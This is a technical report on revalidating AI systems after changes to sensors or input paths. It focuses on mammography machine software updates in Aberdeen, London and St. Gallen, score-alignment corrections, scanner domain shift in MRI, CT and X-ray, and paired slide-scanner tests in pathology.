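# Revalidating AI systems when the deployment sensor or interface changes

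## What changes when a sensor or interface changes

Revalidation means testing an AI system again after a change to find out whether earlier evidence about it still holds. The obvious reason to revalidate is a change to the model, the trained program at the centre of the system. A change to the input path is also a reason, because the model works only on what reaches it through that path. The input path is everything between the world and the model, such as a camera or scanner, the software that processes its output, a file format, a tool, or a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the numbered pieces a language model reads). Input paths change frequently, often for reasons unrelated to AI, as when hospitals replace scanners, space agencies revise data formats, carmakers drop sensors, or software teams rename database fields.

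Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated one such change. They trained a neural network to find breast cancer on mammograms and fixed a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. They then ran 250 cases a week through it and, partway along, sharpened the images, as a manufacturer's software update might. Although the network and threshold were unchanged, the balance between missed cancers and false alarms shifted suddenly and by a lot. In one Scottish region, a real software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women whom an AI system would have called back for further tests.

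Clinics could encounter this often. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected data on 498 machines in the United Kingdom. They found seven models in use, each with two to seven versions of its workstation software, as well as differences in image processing, X-ray dose and the paddles that compress the breast. They also warn that clinics sometimes cannot reverse an update that disrupts an AI system.

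### The system as a chain

Most of the systems in question fit one chain:

world → sensor → processing → model → threshold → action

Let w be a state of the world (a woman's breast tissue, a stretch of road, a question someone wants answered), g the input path and f the model. The model's score is f(g(w)), and the system acts when the score meets or exceeds a threshold t, that is, when f(g(w)) ≥ t.

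To test such a system, people take many examples of w for which they know the truth, run each one through g and then f, and count the errors. This measures how well f and g work together. If g′ then replaces g, the system computes f(g′(w)), but the old test did not include g′. The old result carries over only with a further premise. For example, g′(w) might equal g(w) in every case that matters, the two might differ only in ways that don't affect f's output, or somebody might know the difference and undo it before the data reach f. Any of these may well be true, but none of them follows from the old result, however large the test was.

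Retraining f cannot restore a distinction that g′ loses. Suppose g gives different outputs for a small tumour and a harmless cyst, but g′ gives the same output for both. Then f(g′(w)) is the same for both, however f is retrained.

### Ten invented women

Suppose ten women attend a screening clinic, and three of them have cancer. The clinic recalls everyone who scores 0.40 or more. Then a software update on the mammography machine raises every score by 0.20.

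| Woman | Cancer? | Score before update | Recalled? | Score after update | Recalled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.70 | yes | 0.90 | yes |
| B | yes | 0.55 | yes | 0.75 | yes |
| C | no | 0.45 | yes | 0.65 | yes |
| D | yes | 0.30 | no | 0.50 | yes |
| E | no | 0.25 | no | 0.45 | yes |
| F | no | 0.24 | no | 0.44 | yes |
| G | no | 0.22 | no | 0.42 | yes |
| H | no | 0.14 | no | 0.34 | no |
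| I | no | 0.10 | no | 0.30 | no |
| J | no | 0.05 | no | 0.25 | no |

Before the update, sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the system recalls, is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall, is 6 out of 7, or 86%. The recall rate, the share of all the women who are recalled, is 30%. (Machine-learning papers often use "recall" on its own to mean sensitivity.) After the update, sensitivity rises to 100%, so anyone who checked only for missed cancers would conclude that the system had improved, but specificity drops to 43% and the recall rate rises to 70%.

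AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model scores a random woman with cancer above a random woman without it. The table holds 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the model orders all of them correctly except one, in which D, who has cancer, scores below C, who does not. So AUC is 20/21, about 0.95. The update leaves it unchanged, because adding 0.20 to both scores in a pair cannot change which is higher. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faulty proxy estimates, proves the same for any strictly increasing function h. If S₁ is the score of a positive case and S₀ that of a negative one, AUC is the probability that S₁ > S₀, and h(S₁) > h(S₀) exactly when S₁ > S₀. A cap on scores at 1.00 is not strictly increasing, so several women may end up tied at the cap, and AUC then depends on how one counts ties.

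Calibration is how closely the scores match actual rates of disease, so about 30% of women who score 0.30 should have cancer. The weakest test of calibration compares only the mean score with the overall cancer rate. The invented clinic passes this test before the update, with a mean score of 0.30 and cancer in 3 women out of 10. After the update, it fails because the mean score rises to 0.50 while the same three women have cancer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the scores become too low instead. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and clinicians often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 leaves the AUC at 0.91, but no woman can then score above 1%, so the model would never support advanced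 surgery.

Moving the threshold to 0.60 fixes the problem in the invented clinic, which then recalls A, B and C as before. Real shifts are more complicated than a constant change in every score, but they can also leave the ranking intact while making the old threshold unsuitable. When Roschewitz and colleagues tested their 2023 network on mammograms from three makes of machine not used in its development, AUC stayed largely the same, but the gap between sensitivity and specificity widened. The expected calibration error, an average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.29 on one unseen scanner, compared with 0.13 on the reference machine.

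The reassurance about AUC holds only if every score goes through the same strictly increasing change, which won't happen in a clinic that runs old and new machines side by side. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, note that such a change preserves the ordering of the scores, while a separate change in each group can alter the ordering once the groups are pooled. If B, C, E, F and G in the table are scored on the updated machine and the other five women on the old one, each machine ranks its own five perfectly, but the AUC for all ten falls from 0.95 to 0.81 because D's unraised 0.30 is now below the raised scores of four healthy women.

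### Acquisition, population and prevalence

The clinic's recall rate could also have jumped with no change to the machine at all, if more of the women had cancer. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, supply names for the possibilities. They treat an image as an imperfect measurement of an anatomy that nobody observes directly. In an acquisition shift the relation between anatomy and image changes, through a new scanner, say, or a new resolution or protocol. The people stay the same, and g becomes g′. In a population shift the people differ, in age or ethnicity or habits. In a prevalence shift the condition becomes more or less common. The last two alter the mix of w and leave g alone. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) puts acquisition shift in nearly the same terms, as a change in the mapping x = f(z) from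 a hidden state z to the data x. (The f in that formula is the g used here.)

It is important to tell these apart because the remedy for one can do harm in another. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a change in image characteristics can move a model's scores much as a change in prevalence does. Lightly recalibrating the outputs often corrects for a prevalence shift, but it may make calibration drastically worse if the scanner caused the change. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. The 2023 paper's correction maps the new machine's score distribution onto the old machine's, assuming that prevalence has stayed roughly constant. If more women actually had cancer, the mapping would push scores back down and keep the recall rate where it was.

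Scores alone give little warning of a new scanner. In the 2024 experiments on mammograms, with a sample of 250 examinations, a test that compared score distributions detected 25% of acquisition shifts. Tests that compared image features detected at least 80% with every feature extractor except one with random weights.

These shifts often occur together. Castro and colleagues give a hypothetical example that combines an acquisition shift with a population shift: researchers develop a brain-tumour model on high-resolution 3-tesla scans of mostly older patients, and hospitals then use it with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners on patients of other ages. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, in which they ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 London sites. AUC was 0.98, the same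 as in their retrospective study. But the threshold, which was based on images some years old, gave AI recall rates of 11.3% and 12.3% at the two screening services, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They point to newer machines, more specific human readers and a different mix of cases, but do not say how much each contributed.

*Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes institutional shift, which comes from moving a model to a new hospital, from operational shift, which comes from the passage of time at one hospital, but it recommends repeated local validation whatever the cause. That seems right for detecting a failure, but it helps less with choosing the repair. A paired test avoids much of this difficulty by passing the same cases through the old and new input paths, which holds w fixed.

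### Five kinds of change

How much old evidence survives depends mostly on how g′ relates to g, and less on what somebody bought or installed.

The mildest change is a re-encoding, g′(w) = h(g(w)), where h is known and invertible, such as adding a constant to every pixel value. Applying the inverse of h to the new data gives the model exactly the input it would have received before the change. All the old evidence then still applies, provided that the correction runs exactly once on every file. In *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) offer a thought experiment in which replacing a sensor amounts to a re-encoding of this kind. The model's error rate climbs after the replacement, and recalibration reveals that the new sensor adds a systematic offset. Correcting the offset returns the errors to their old pattern without any change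 to the model.

A physical change of sensor rarely comes with a convenient h. A new scanner may differ from the old one in noise, sharpness and colour, and some of the difference will vary from case to case. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation* of digital pathology tools treats a new scanner model as a major change that warrants comprehensive revalidation, and a replacement of the same model as needing a more limited equivalence check.

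Matching accuracy on the old and new sensors is weaker reassurance than it looks. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two simple models to infer temperature from partly different sets of air-quality sensors. They had comparable errors, comparable calibration and a similar tolerance of added noise. Yet the gap between their readings varied systematically with the true temperature. A threshold set near one end of the scale would therefore behave differently under the two, and an average error would not reveal it. (The models differed here as well as the sensors, so the experiment does not isolate g.)

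A change can also remove an input, as when a carmaker removes radar and keeps the cameras. The camera images may be identical to the old ones, but f has one fewer source of information, and engineers must either replace the missing input with an estimate or retrain f to work without it. If the lost sensor helped mainly in rare conditions, such as thick fog, average performance over ordinary driving may hardly change.

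Existing tests don't cover a newly added input channel. A language model that gains the ability to take images may handle plain text just as it did before, but its old tests contain no images, so they don't show how it handles them. Users can also now use images to make requests that developers tested only as typed text.

The remaining kind of change is at the end of the chain, where the system acts. Developers may give a language model a new tool or alter a tool's schema, which describes the tool's name, parameters and outputs to the model. An output that used to be text on a screen can then delete a file or send a payment. Even if the model answers the old test questions exactly as before, a wrong answer could have quite different consequences. Tools usually also return results to the model, so adding a tool tends to add a new part to g.

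All five are distinct from a model update, in which f becomes f′. Makers of commercial systems update those too, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that mammography products with regulatory clearance get new software regularly. The trouble is that f and g often change in the same release. A new tokenizer normally requires at least some retraining, because the model's parameters are tied to the old numbered pieces, and a language model usually needs training before it can use images at all. Anyone who then compares the old system with the new one measures the sum of two effects:

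f′(g′(w)) − f(g(w)) = [f′(g′(w)) − f(g′(w))] + [f(g′(w)) − f(g(w))]

The first bracket is the effect of the new model, and the second is the effect of the new input path. Separating them requires running the old model on the new inputs, which is possible after a scanner upgrade but may be impossible after a change of tokenizer. The two effects can also cancel. The overall score can stay the same despite a harmful change in g if an improvement in f offsets it, at least on the test cases.

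### Which evidence is at stake

"The system passed its tests" usually combines several claims, and a change of input path can make some of them false while the rest stay true. In both earlier examples, the invented clinic and London, the change affected ranking ability and thresholds differently.

Overall figures can look healthy even when error rates in some subgroups are poor. Kelly and colleagues found broadly consistent performance across three manufacturers in their retrospective data. But among one manufacturer's machines, the AI recall rate was 10.9% on a newer model (4,692 cases) and 6.3% on an older one (77,840 cases). Because the newer model accounted for so few cases, the difference barely affected the pooled rate. Subgroup evidence is also slow to rebuild. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes roughly 150 to 200 screen-detected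 cancers in each subgroup, or some 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. A clinic can check its recall rate on a new machine within weeks, but it may take years to check sensitivity in a small ethnic group.

For language models, the evidence includes refusal behaviour, or how reliably the model declines harmful requests. Developers measure this with particular requests in particular formats, and they measure mathematics and coding ability with other test sets. After the input path changes, either the refusal rate or the mathematics and coding scores could fall while the other stays the same.

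A hazard analysis sets out what could go wrong with a system, how bad each outcome would be and which safeguards are in place. It rests more on argument than on scores. If the analysis relied on radar to catch what the cameras miss, removing the radar invalidates one of its premises, regardless of the new accuracy figures. A shifted threshold may leave the list of hazards intact and change only how often each one occurs. The re-encoding looks harmless but adds a hazard, since someone can now forget to apply the correction or apply it twice.

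## Breast screening: new mammography machines and software

Screening services in the United Kingdom have two people read each woman's mammograms and a third settle any disagreement. Several companies sell AI systems that could do one of the two readings. When researchers in Aberdeen tested one of these systems, Mia, on the records of their regional screening service, they found an unusually clear example of a machine update disrupting an AI system that had not itself changed.

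### One software update in Aberdeen

The researchers ran Mia retrospectively on 55,916 screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019, so its output had no effect on anyone's care. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines, and nobody knew of any difference between them when the study began. Mia's maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had trained it on images from four manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on the Lorad Selenia, an older Hologic machine.

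The first problem, which was unrelated to updates, was that Kheiron's preset threshold was too low for these machines. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1. At the preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, and it flagged 97.3% of the cancers that screening had found.

The researchers gave Kheiron a sample of 16,204 examinations, which it used to derive a threshold of 0.2938 for the site. Even with this threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, on dates that differed between machines. A software upgrade from version 1.7 to version 1.8 coincided with the jumps and explained them. The upgrade was recorded in the mammogram files, which hospitals store in a standard format called DICOM. Each file has a header that includes the version of the software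 that produced the image. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept the old version throughout.

Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% after it. The first human reader, a role shared by 11 people, recalled between 3.8% and 6.9% of women a month before the upgrade and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it. The first reader's sensitivity rose from 85.4% to 87.9% and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%, so the upgrade did not visibly worsen the human readers' performance.

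No woman had her mammogram taken under both software versions, so this was not a paired test, but the staggered update dates give much of the same protection against confounding. To explain the result, a change in the women attending, or in how many of them had cancer, would have had to coincide with each machine's update, and it would probably have changed the human recall rate too.

Kheiron then set two thresholds, 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. A woman who scores 0.35 is recalled if her machine runs version 1.7 but not if it runs version 1.8. The higher threshold is based on few cancers. The dataset held 66 screen-detected cancers from after the upgrade, compared with 384 from before it. The calibration sample included so few of the 66 that the researchers gave Kheiron 35 extra cases, all from one machine, to make the threshold less affected by chance.

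On the 45,444 examinations held out for testing, the two thresholds together cut Mia's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. Mia would have caught 277 of the 303 screen-detected cancers (91.4%), while the first reader caught 261 (86.1%). But most of those 303 cancers predate the upgrade, so the 91.4% is weak evidence of Mia's sensitivity on the new software. Mia's recall rate was still well above the first reader's 5.4% and the 9% ceiling that British standards set for double reading with arbitration. It also still varied from 11.9% to 15.5% across the five supposedly identical machines.

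It remains unclear which part of the upgrade caused the rise in recalls. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a change in sharpness that was hardly visible to the human eye. They identify the software as version 1.10.0.412, which brought a higher X-ray dose for small breasts and an optional change to how the edge of the breast appears. The Aberdeen team read different version numbers from the headers, and Mackenzie and colleagues also put the rise in recalls at about fourfold, not threefold. Headers are more useful for dating a change than for explaining it, because each manufacturer keeps the image-processing settings in a different place, often as a string of letters and numbers with no published key. On the newest Hologic software in their audit, a single header field held 145 values.

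*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes the episode slightly inaccurately. In its case study, the recall rate tripled after the upgrade and the AI flagged nearly 50% of examinations as a result, which combines two separate events. The figure near 50% came from applying Kheiron's preset threshold to the whole dataset, most of which predates the upgrade. With the site's own threshold, the rate reached 38.6% in the worst month after the upgrade. A hospital can discover a badly placed preset threshold before it switches the system on, but the tripling occurred with a threshold that Kheiron had already fitted to the site, so a hospital that had done its local testing properly could still have been affected.

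The case study also describes Mia as being in clinical use at the time. Mia would have recalled 47 of the 138 women in the test data with interval cancers (34.1%), which are cancers found between screening rounds, but the case study describes the recalibrated system as highly sensitive to them.

When the Aberdeen service used Mia live in 2023, it paused all changes to mammography hardware and software for the length of the study as a precaution, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). Kheiron recommended recalibrating first, but time and governance constraints ruled that out, so the team reused thresholds from the earlier data. Mia's recall rate was 14.6% among the 10,889 women, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective test. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due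 to chance or to a change in the machines' software before the study began. Mia had also moved from version 2 to version 3 since the retrospective test, so the new version is another possible cause.

The extra recalls did little harm there, because the service used Mia only to prompt an additional human review. Staff reviewed 1,345 examinations that Mia had flagged but the two readers had not recalled. They called back 55 women and found 11 additional cancers. A misplaced threshold would have done far more harm if the women Mia flagged had gone straight to further tests. It is also hard to keep the equipment unchanged for longer than a study, since machines wear out and manufacturers retire old software.

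### Three machines in Switzerland

The error in Aberdeen was easy to notice because a threshold that is too low for a machine causes many extra recalls. The opposite error, setting the threshold too high, is harder to notice because it reduces recalls.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from the screening programme of the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The mammograms were taken in 2022 and 2023 at six sites, on three models of machine. ProFound AI scores each examination from 0 to 100. They chose the threshold score that maximised the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which was 23 for all the machines pooled. They then chose a threshold for each machine model separately in the same way.

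| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips MicroDose L50 | GE Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Cancers, including interval cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at the common threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
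| Specificity at the common threshold | 76.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% |
| Machine's own best threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Specificity at its own threshold | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% |

With the common threshold, the system missed 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on Philips images but only 4 of the 82 on images from the other two machines, even though the Philips machines looked the best of the three by number of women flagged. Each machine was used on different women, so equipment is not the only possible cause. After Blum and colleagues adjusted for breast density, age, family history, earlier breast surgery and whether it was a woman's first screening, the Philips scores were still about 10 points lower on average.

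Separate thresholds helped overall. The share of mammograms flagged fell by nearly a third, from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the system caught two more screen-detected cancers. On the Philips machines, sensitivity rose from 65.7% to 77.1%, still well below that of the other two. Blum and colleagues call the performance poor even after the correction and raise the possibility of not using the AI on that device.

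That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The improvement on the Philips machines was 4 cancers out of 35, and the 95% confidence interval for the final sensitivity runs from 59.9% to 89.6%. Part of the remaining gap also comes from where the Youden index set the threshold, since the Philips machines kept the highest specificity. Their average of sensitivity and specificity is 84.6%, compared with 87.7% for Siemens and 86.8% for GE. However, with so few cancers, Blum and colleagues had to choose the thresholds and measure performance on the same data, which tends to inflate the results for every machine.

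They suspect that the system was trained on too few images from the Philips device. An executive of its maker, iCAD, told them that the roughly six million training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, though the company has published no details. If so, the system needs further training rather than a better threshold. It was licensed for all three devices, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed so much. A radiologist who reads images from all three in one session could easily be reassured by a low Philips score.

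*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (2023) reports a smaller gap of the same kind. One product had an AUC of 0.93 on Siemens machines and 0.92 on a second vendor's. With the same threshold on both, its sensitivity was 90.1% on the Siemens machines and 81.8% on the second vendor's.

### What the London results can be blamed on

Google's mammography system, which Kelly and colleagues tested, had a recall rate of 10.9% on the newer Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions, which was also the model in Aberdeen. Its rate was 6.3% on the older Lorad Selenia, the model on which Kheiron had calibrated Mia. Two systems from unrelated developers thus recalled too many women on the same newer model, which strengthens the case that the machine was responsible but doesn't prove it. Different women attended each machine, and Kelly and colleagues set thresholds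 separately for each screening service, so some of the gap could reflect which services had the newer machines.

The silent trial at 12 London sites is harder to interpret. It ran from November 2023 to February 2024, with initial thresholds based on images taken around 2016. After about two weeks the team checked the recall rates, the only useful measure available that early because confirmed diagnoses take longer. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. It was about seven points above at both services, so they raised the thresholds.

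At one service the AI's recall rate then fell from 11.3% to 6.7%, two points above the human rate of 4.7%. At the other it fell only from 12.3% to 10%, more than five points above the human rate. AUC stayed at 0.98.

Newer machines were only one possible cause, because the human readers and the mix of cases had also changed. For example, the share of women with cancer differed between the weeks before and after the reset. The difference between the two Hologic models in the retrospective data can be attributed to equipment with some confidence. The London recall rates show that an old threshold had stopped working, and new machines are a likely contributor, but nobody imaged the same women on both old and new machines to measure how much the machines contributed.

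Local data did not prevent this. According to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a paper from the same research programme, the developer used 10,000 cases from each screening centre to set its threshold, and planned to do the same before any clinical use in the national programme. That many cases make the threshold precise for the machines that produced them, but don't help with machines installed later.

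For the same reason, collections of past mammograms come mostly from older machines and software than clinics now use. In the dataset that *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) describes, one combination of software versions on the old Lorad Selenia accounts for 45.8% of all examinations. The Selenia Dimensions accounts for 1.8% with version 1.7 and 2.5% with version 1.8. A developer could train and test on such a collection and report good results for Hologic machines, yet have almost no evidence about the versions used before and after the Aberdeen upgrade.

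### Aligning the scores automatically

Recalibrating by hand requires confirmed cancers, which take months or years to accumulate on a new machine. Roschewitz and colleagues proposed a correction that does not need confirmed cancers. Several of them worked for Kheiron, and their paper cites the Aberdeen results.

Their method, unsupervised prediction alignment, matches scores by rank. The developer keeps a reference set of scores from a machine on which the threshold is known to work, then collects scores from the new machine. Suppose that on the old machine a score of 0.40 exceeds 95% of all scores, and on the new machine it takes 0.60 to exceed 95%. The method converts 0.60 on the new machine to 0.40, does the same at every other rank, and leaves the threshold alone. If F_old(s) is the share of scores at or below s on the old machine, and F_new(s) the same for the new one, the corrected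 score is

s′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

In practice the computer has only a finite sample of scores, so it draws straight lines between the points. Each machine has its own conversion, so a clinic can run old and new machines side by side, and updating one does not affect the others.

Roschewitz and colleagues set their network's threshold on Hologic images, at the point where sensitivity and specificity were equal, and then tested it on three other makes of machine. Alignment largely restored that balance on all three. The Youden index rose from 0.295 to 0.651 on the IMS Giotto machines, which served four Hungarian sites, but barely changed on Siemens (0.599 to 0.594) and GE (0.644 to 0.640). On those two makes, alignment traded one kind of error for the other and left their combined rate about the same, which can still be useful if the clinic chose its balance of errors for a reason.

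The method is also quick, since about 250 examinations from the new machine were enough in these tests. The researchers recommend around 500, which many screening sites collect in days. When they simulated a sharpening update and refitted the conversion every week on the previous two weeks' images, the balance recovered almost immediately.

Aligning the scores works only if the model ranks women as well on the new machine as on the old one, because a conversion that preserves the order of the scores cannot correct a worse ranking. The share of women with cancer must also stay about the same. If a clinic recalls 50 women in every 1,000 and the number with cancer rises from 8 to 16, the aligned system will still recall about 50.

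In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, one anonymous reviewer objected to both assumptions. The reviewer asked what would stop the method, if it runs automatically, from "correcting" a change that did not come from the scanner. The reviewer also doubted that ranking would generally hold after a change of manufacturer, because detectors, X-ray filters and processing differ. Since the Giotto images were Hungarian and the rest British, the reviewer asked how anyone could tell a difference between machines from a difference between populations.

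Roschewitz and colleagues replied on ranking that their models had kept their AUC across four manufacturers. They conceded that this is not guaranteed and that the Hungarian women may have differed from the British ones in unknown ways, but noted that the method had still restored the intended balance. They conceded more on automatic use, and now recommend monitoring the patients' characteristics and the images alongside the scores, and waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that a person can look for other causes. The published paper advises against automatic recalibration when the cause of a shift is unknown.

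They also added an experiment on tissue images, in which they left the scanning unchanged and altered only the proportion of positive cases. The more that proportion changed, the more the method adjusted the scores. They present this as evidence that alignment can help detect a change in prevalence, and it can, in the sense that a large adjustment is a warning, although its size does not show the cause. The result also supports the reviewer's point, because the method adjusted the scores even though the scanner had not changed.

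So the reply explains well how to use the method but doesn't resolve the underlying objection. In a case like Aberdeen's, the image headers show when a machine's software version changed, which the scores do not. If the recall rate jumps on that day and the other machines' rates stay the same, alignment is a reasonable fix, at least until there are enough cancers to check sensitivity. If the rate rises gradually on every machine at once, alignment could hide a real increase in disease. Alignment would also not be enough for the Swiss Philips machines if Blum and colleagues are right that the system needs more training on them.

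### MRI, X-ray and CT

Mammography has the best evidence on this question, partly because national programmes screen so many women in the same way. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in this report across other kinds of scan, in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*. They split each of seven public datasets of MRI, CT and chest X-ray images into two groups by scanner manufacturer. They trained a network on one group and tested it on both, then did the reverse, and ran each of the fourteen resulting settings ten times.

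AUC fell in eleven of the fourteen settings when the manufacturer changed. The average drop was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that CT suffers least because its acquisition is more standardised. An MRI operator can vary several timing parameters that directly alter the contrast between tissues, and these parameters differ between manufacturers.

The order of the three is less certain than the averages suggest. The X-ray figure comes from a single Brazilian dataset, with a loss of 0.018 in one direction and 0.116 in the other. The MRI figure depends mostly on one prostate dataset. A network trained on Siemens scans from that dataset scored 0.791 on other Siemens scans but 0.505, barely better than guessing, on scans from other makers. Some of that drop occurred because the other makers' scans were harder. Even a network trained on those makers' scans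 scored only 0.692 on them, so the loss from training on the wrong scanner was closer to 0.19 than 0.29. These networks were also trained on only one manufacturer's scans or one side of a split, whereas commercial products are usually trained on scans from several manufacturers.

Guo and colleagues measured only AUC, so the small loss for CT is no evidence that a CT threshold would still work on a new scanner. Measurements can also shift, and doctors often act on them in CT. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hospital's audit of an AI tool that counts and measures lung nodules, carried out after a software update. The update changed the model rather than the input path, but the audit used the paired design that the mammography studies lacked, comparing the two versions' results on the same scans. The nodule counts differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured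 size differed by enough to change the follow-up.

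## Pathology: adding a new slide scanner

Pathologists can easily run a paired test of two scanners, whereas a paired test of two mammography machines would expose the women involved to extra X-rays. A laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, mounts it on a glass slide and stains it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that give cell nuclei and their surroundings different colours. A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification to make a whole-slide image, which the AI system takes as input. Scanning leaves the slide intact, so pathologists can scan it again on another scanner.

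The test isolates the effect of the scanner. It doesn't measure differences in how laboratories cut and stain tissue, because both steps happen before scanning.

### What differs between scanners

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, attribute differences in sharpness between scanners to the optics and differences in contrast to the light source. Each manufacturer also processes and compresses images with its own software. The resulting images differ visibly in colour and texture. Pathologists learn to disregard these differences, but a model may not.

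Resolution and file format also vary between scanners. ArteraAI Breast, which estimates the risk of a breast cancer spreading, accepts images from two scanners, the Philips Ultra Fast and the Leica Aperio GT450 DX. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists their settings in its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product. A pixel covers 0.25 micrometres of tissue on the Philips and 0.26 on the Leica, so a cell nucleus 10 micrometres wide spans 40 pixels on the Philips and about 38 on the Leica. The Philips saves images in its own iSyntax format, which Artera's software converts to the common TIFF format using scripts supplied by Philips. The Leica saves SVS files, which are already a type of TIFF and don't go through this conversion. A laboratory that switches between these scanners therefore changes both the optics and the way the software processes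 the files.

### Fifty samples on two scanners

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) warns that such differences may move patients across decision thresholds when nothing relevant in their tissue has changed. The FDA's figures for ArteraAI Breast can be used to count how often this happened in one study.

The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast on 4 May 2026, according to the product's page in Innolitics' database of device records. The software combines images of a surgically removed tumour with the patient's age, the tumour's size and whether cancer has reached the lymph nodes. It calculates a raw score and puts the patient in a Low or High risk group, depending on whether the score exceeds a cut-off.

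Three US laboratories each scanned the same 50 samples on both scanners, once a day on five non-consecutive days, which gave every sample 15 scores per scanner. The FDA reports the variation in these scores separately for each scanner, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean). Each sample's coefficient across its 15 scores was between 0.4% and 8.4% on the Philips and between 0.4% and 4.7% on the Leica. The 8.4% is harmless because it comes from the lowest-scoring sample, which is far below the cut-off.

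Agreement on the risk group was also high, and on these figures the scanners look almost interchangeable. On the Philips, 47 of the 50 samples fell in the same group all 15 times, and on the Leica, 48 did. By each sample's most frequent group, 25 samples were Low and 25 High on the Philips, and 26 were Low and 24 High on the Leica.

The FDA does not compare the two tables sample by sample. The comparison below does so using the FDA's figures, and it assumes that each sample has the same number in both tables. That assumption seems safe because the Philips table lists the samples in order of score and the Leica scores follow nearly the same order, as one would expect if the numbering came from the Philips results.

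| Sample | Mean score, Philips | High-risk results, Philips | Mean score, Leica | High-risk results, Leica | Usual group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30.4 | 7 of 15 | 33.6 | 15 of 15 | Low, then High |
| 26 | 31.6 | 13 of 15 | 28.3 | 0 of 15 | High, then Low |
| 27 | 33.3 | 14 of 15 | 29.3 | 0 of 15 | High, then Low |
| 28 | 36.1 | 15 of 15 | 31.4 | 12 of 15 | High on both |
| 30 | 39.7 | 15 of 15 | 31.0 | 9 of 15 | High on both |

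Samples 25, 26 and 27 change group, so the two scanners lead to different decisions on 3 of the 50 samples, a discordance of 6%. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%. One sample moves up and two move down, so the group totals differ by only one even though three samples change group.

Some disagreement would occur even without a change of scanner. Two scores picked at random from each sample's 15 Philips scores would fall in different groups for about 0.9 of the 50 samples on average, and the figure for two Leica scores is much the same. For one Philips score and one Leica score, it is 2.9, roughly three times as high.

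The samples that wavered on one scanner were stable on the other. All 15 Leica scans put sample 27 in the Low group, and 14 of the 15 Philips scans put it in the High group. A laboratory could therefore find that a new scanner gives repeatable results, yet some patients could still get a different result from the one the old scanner would have given. Sample 25 shows the same problem on a smaller scale between two Philips scanners of the same model. One laboratory's scanner put it in the Low group on all five days, and another's put it in the High group on all five.

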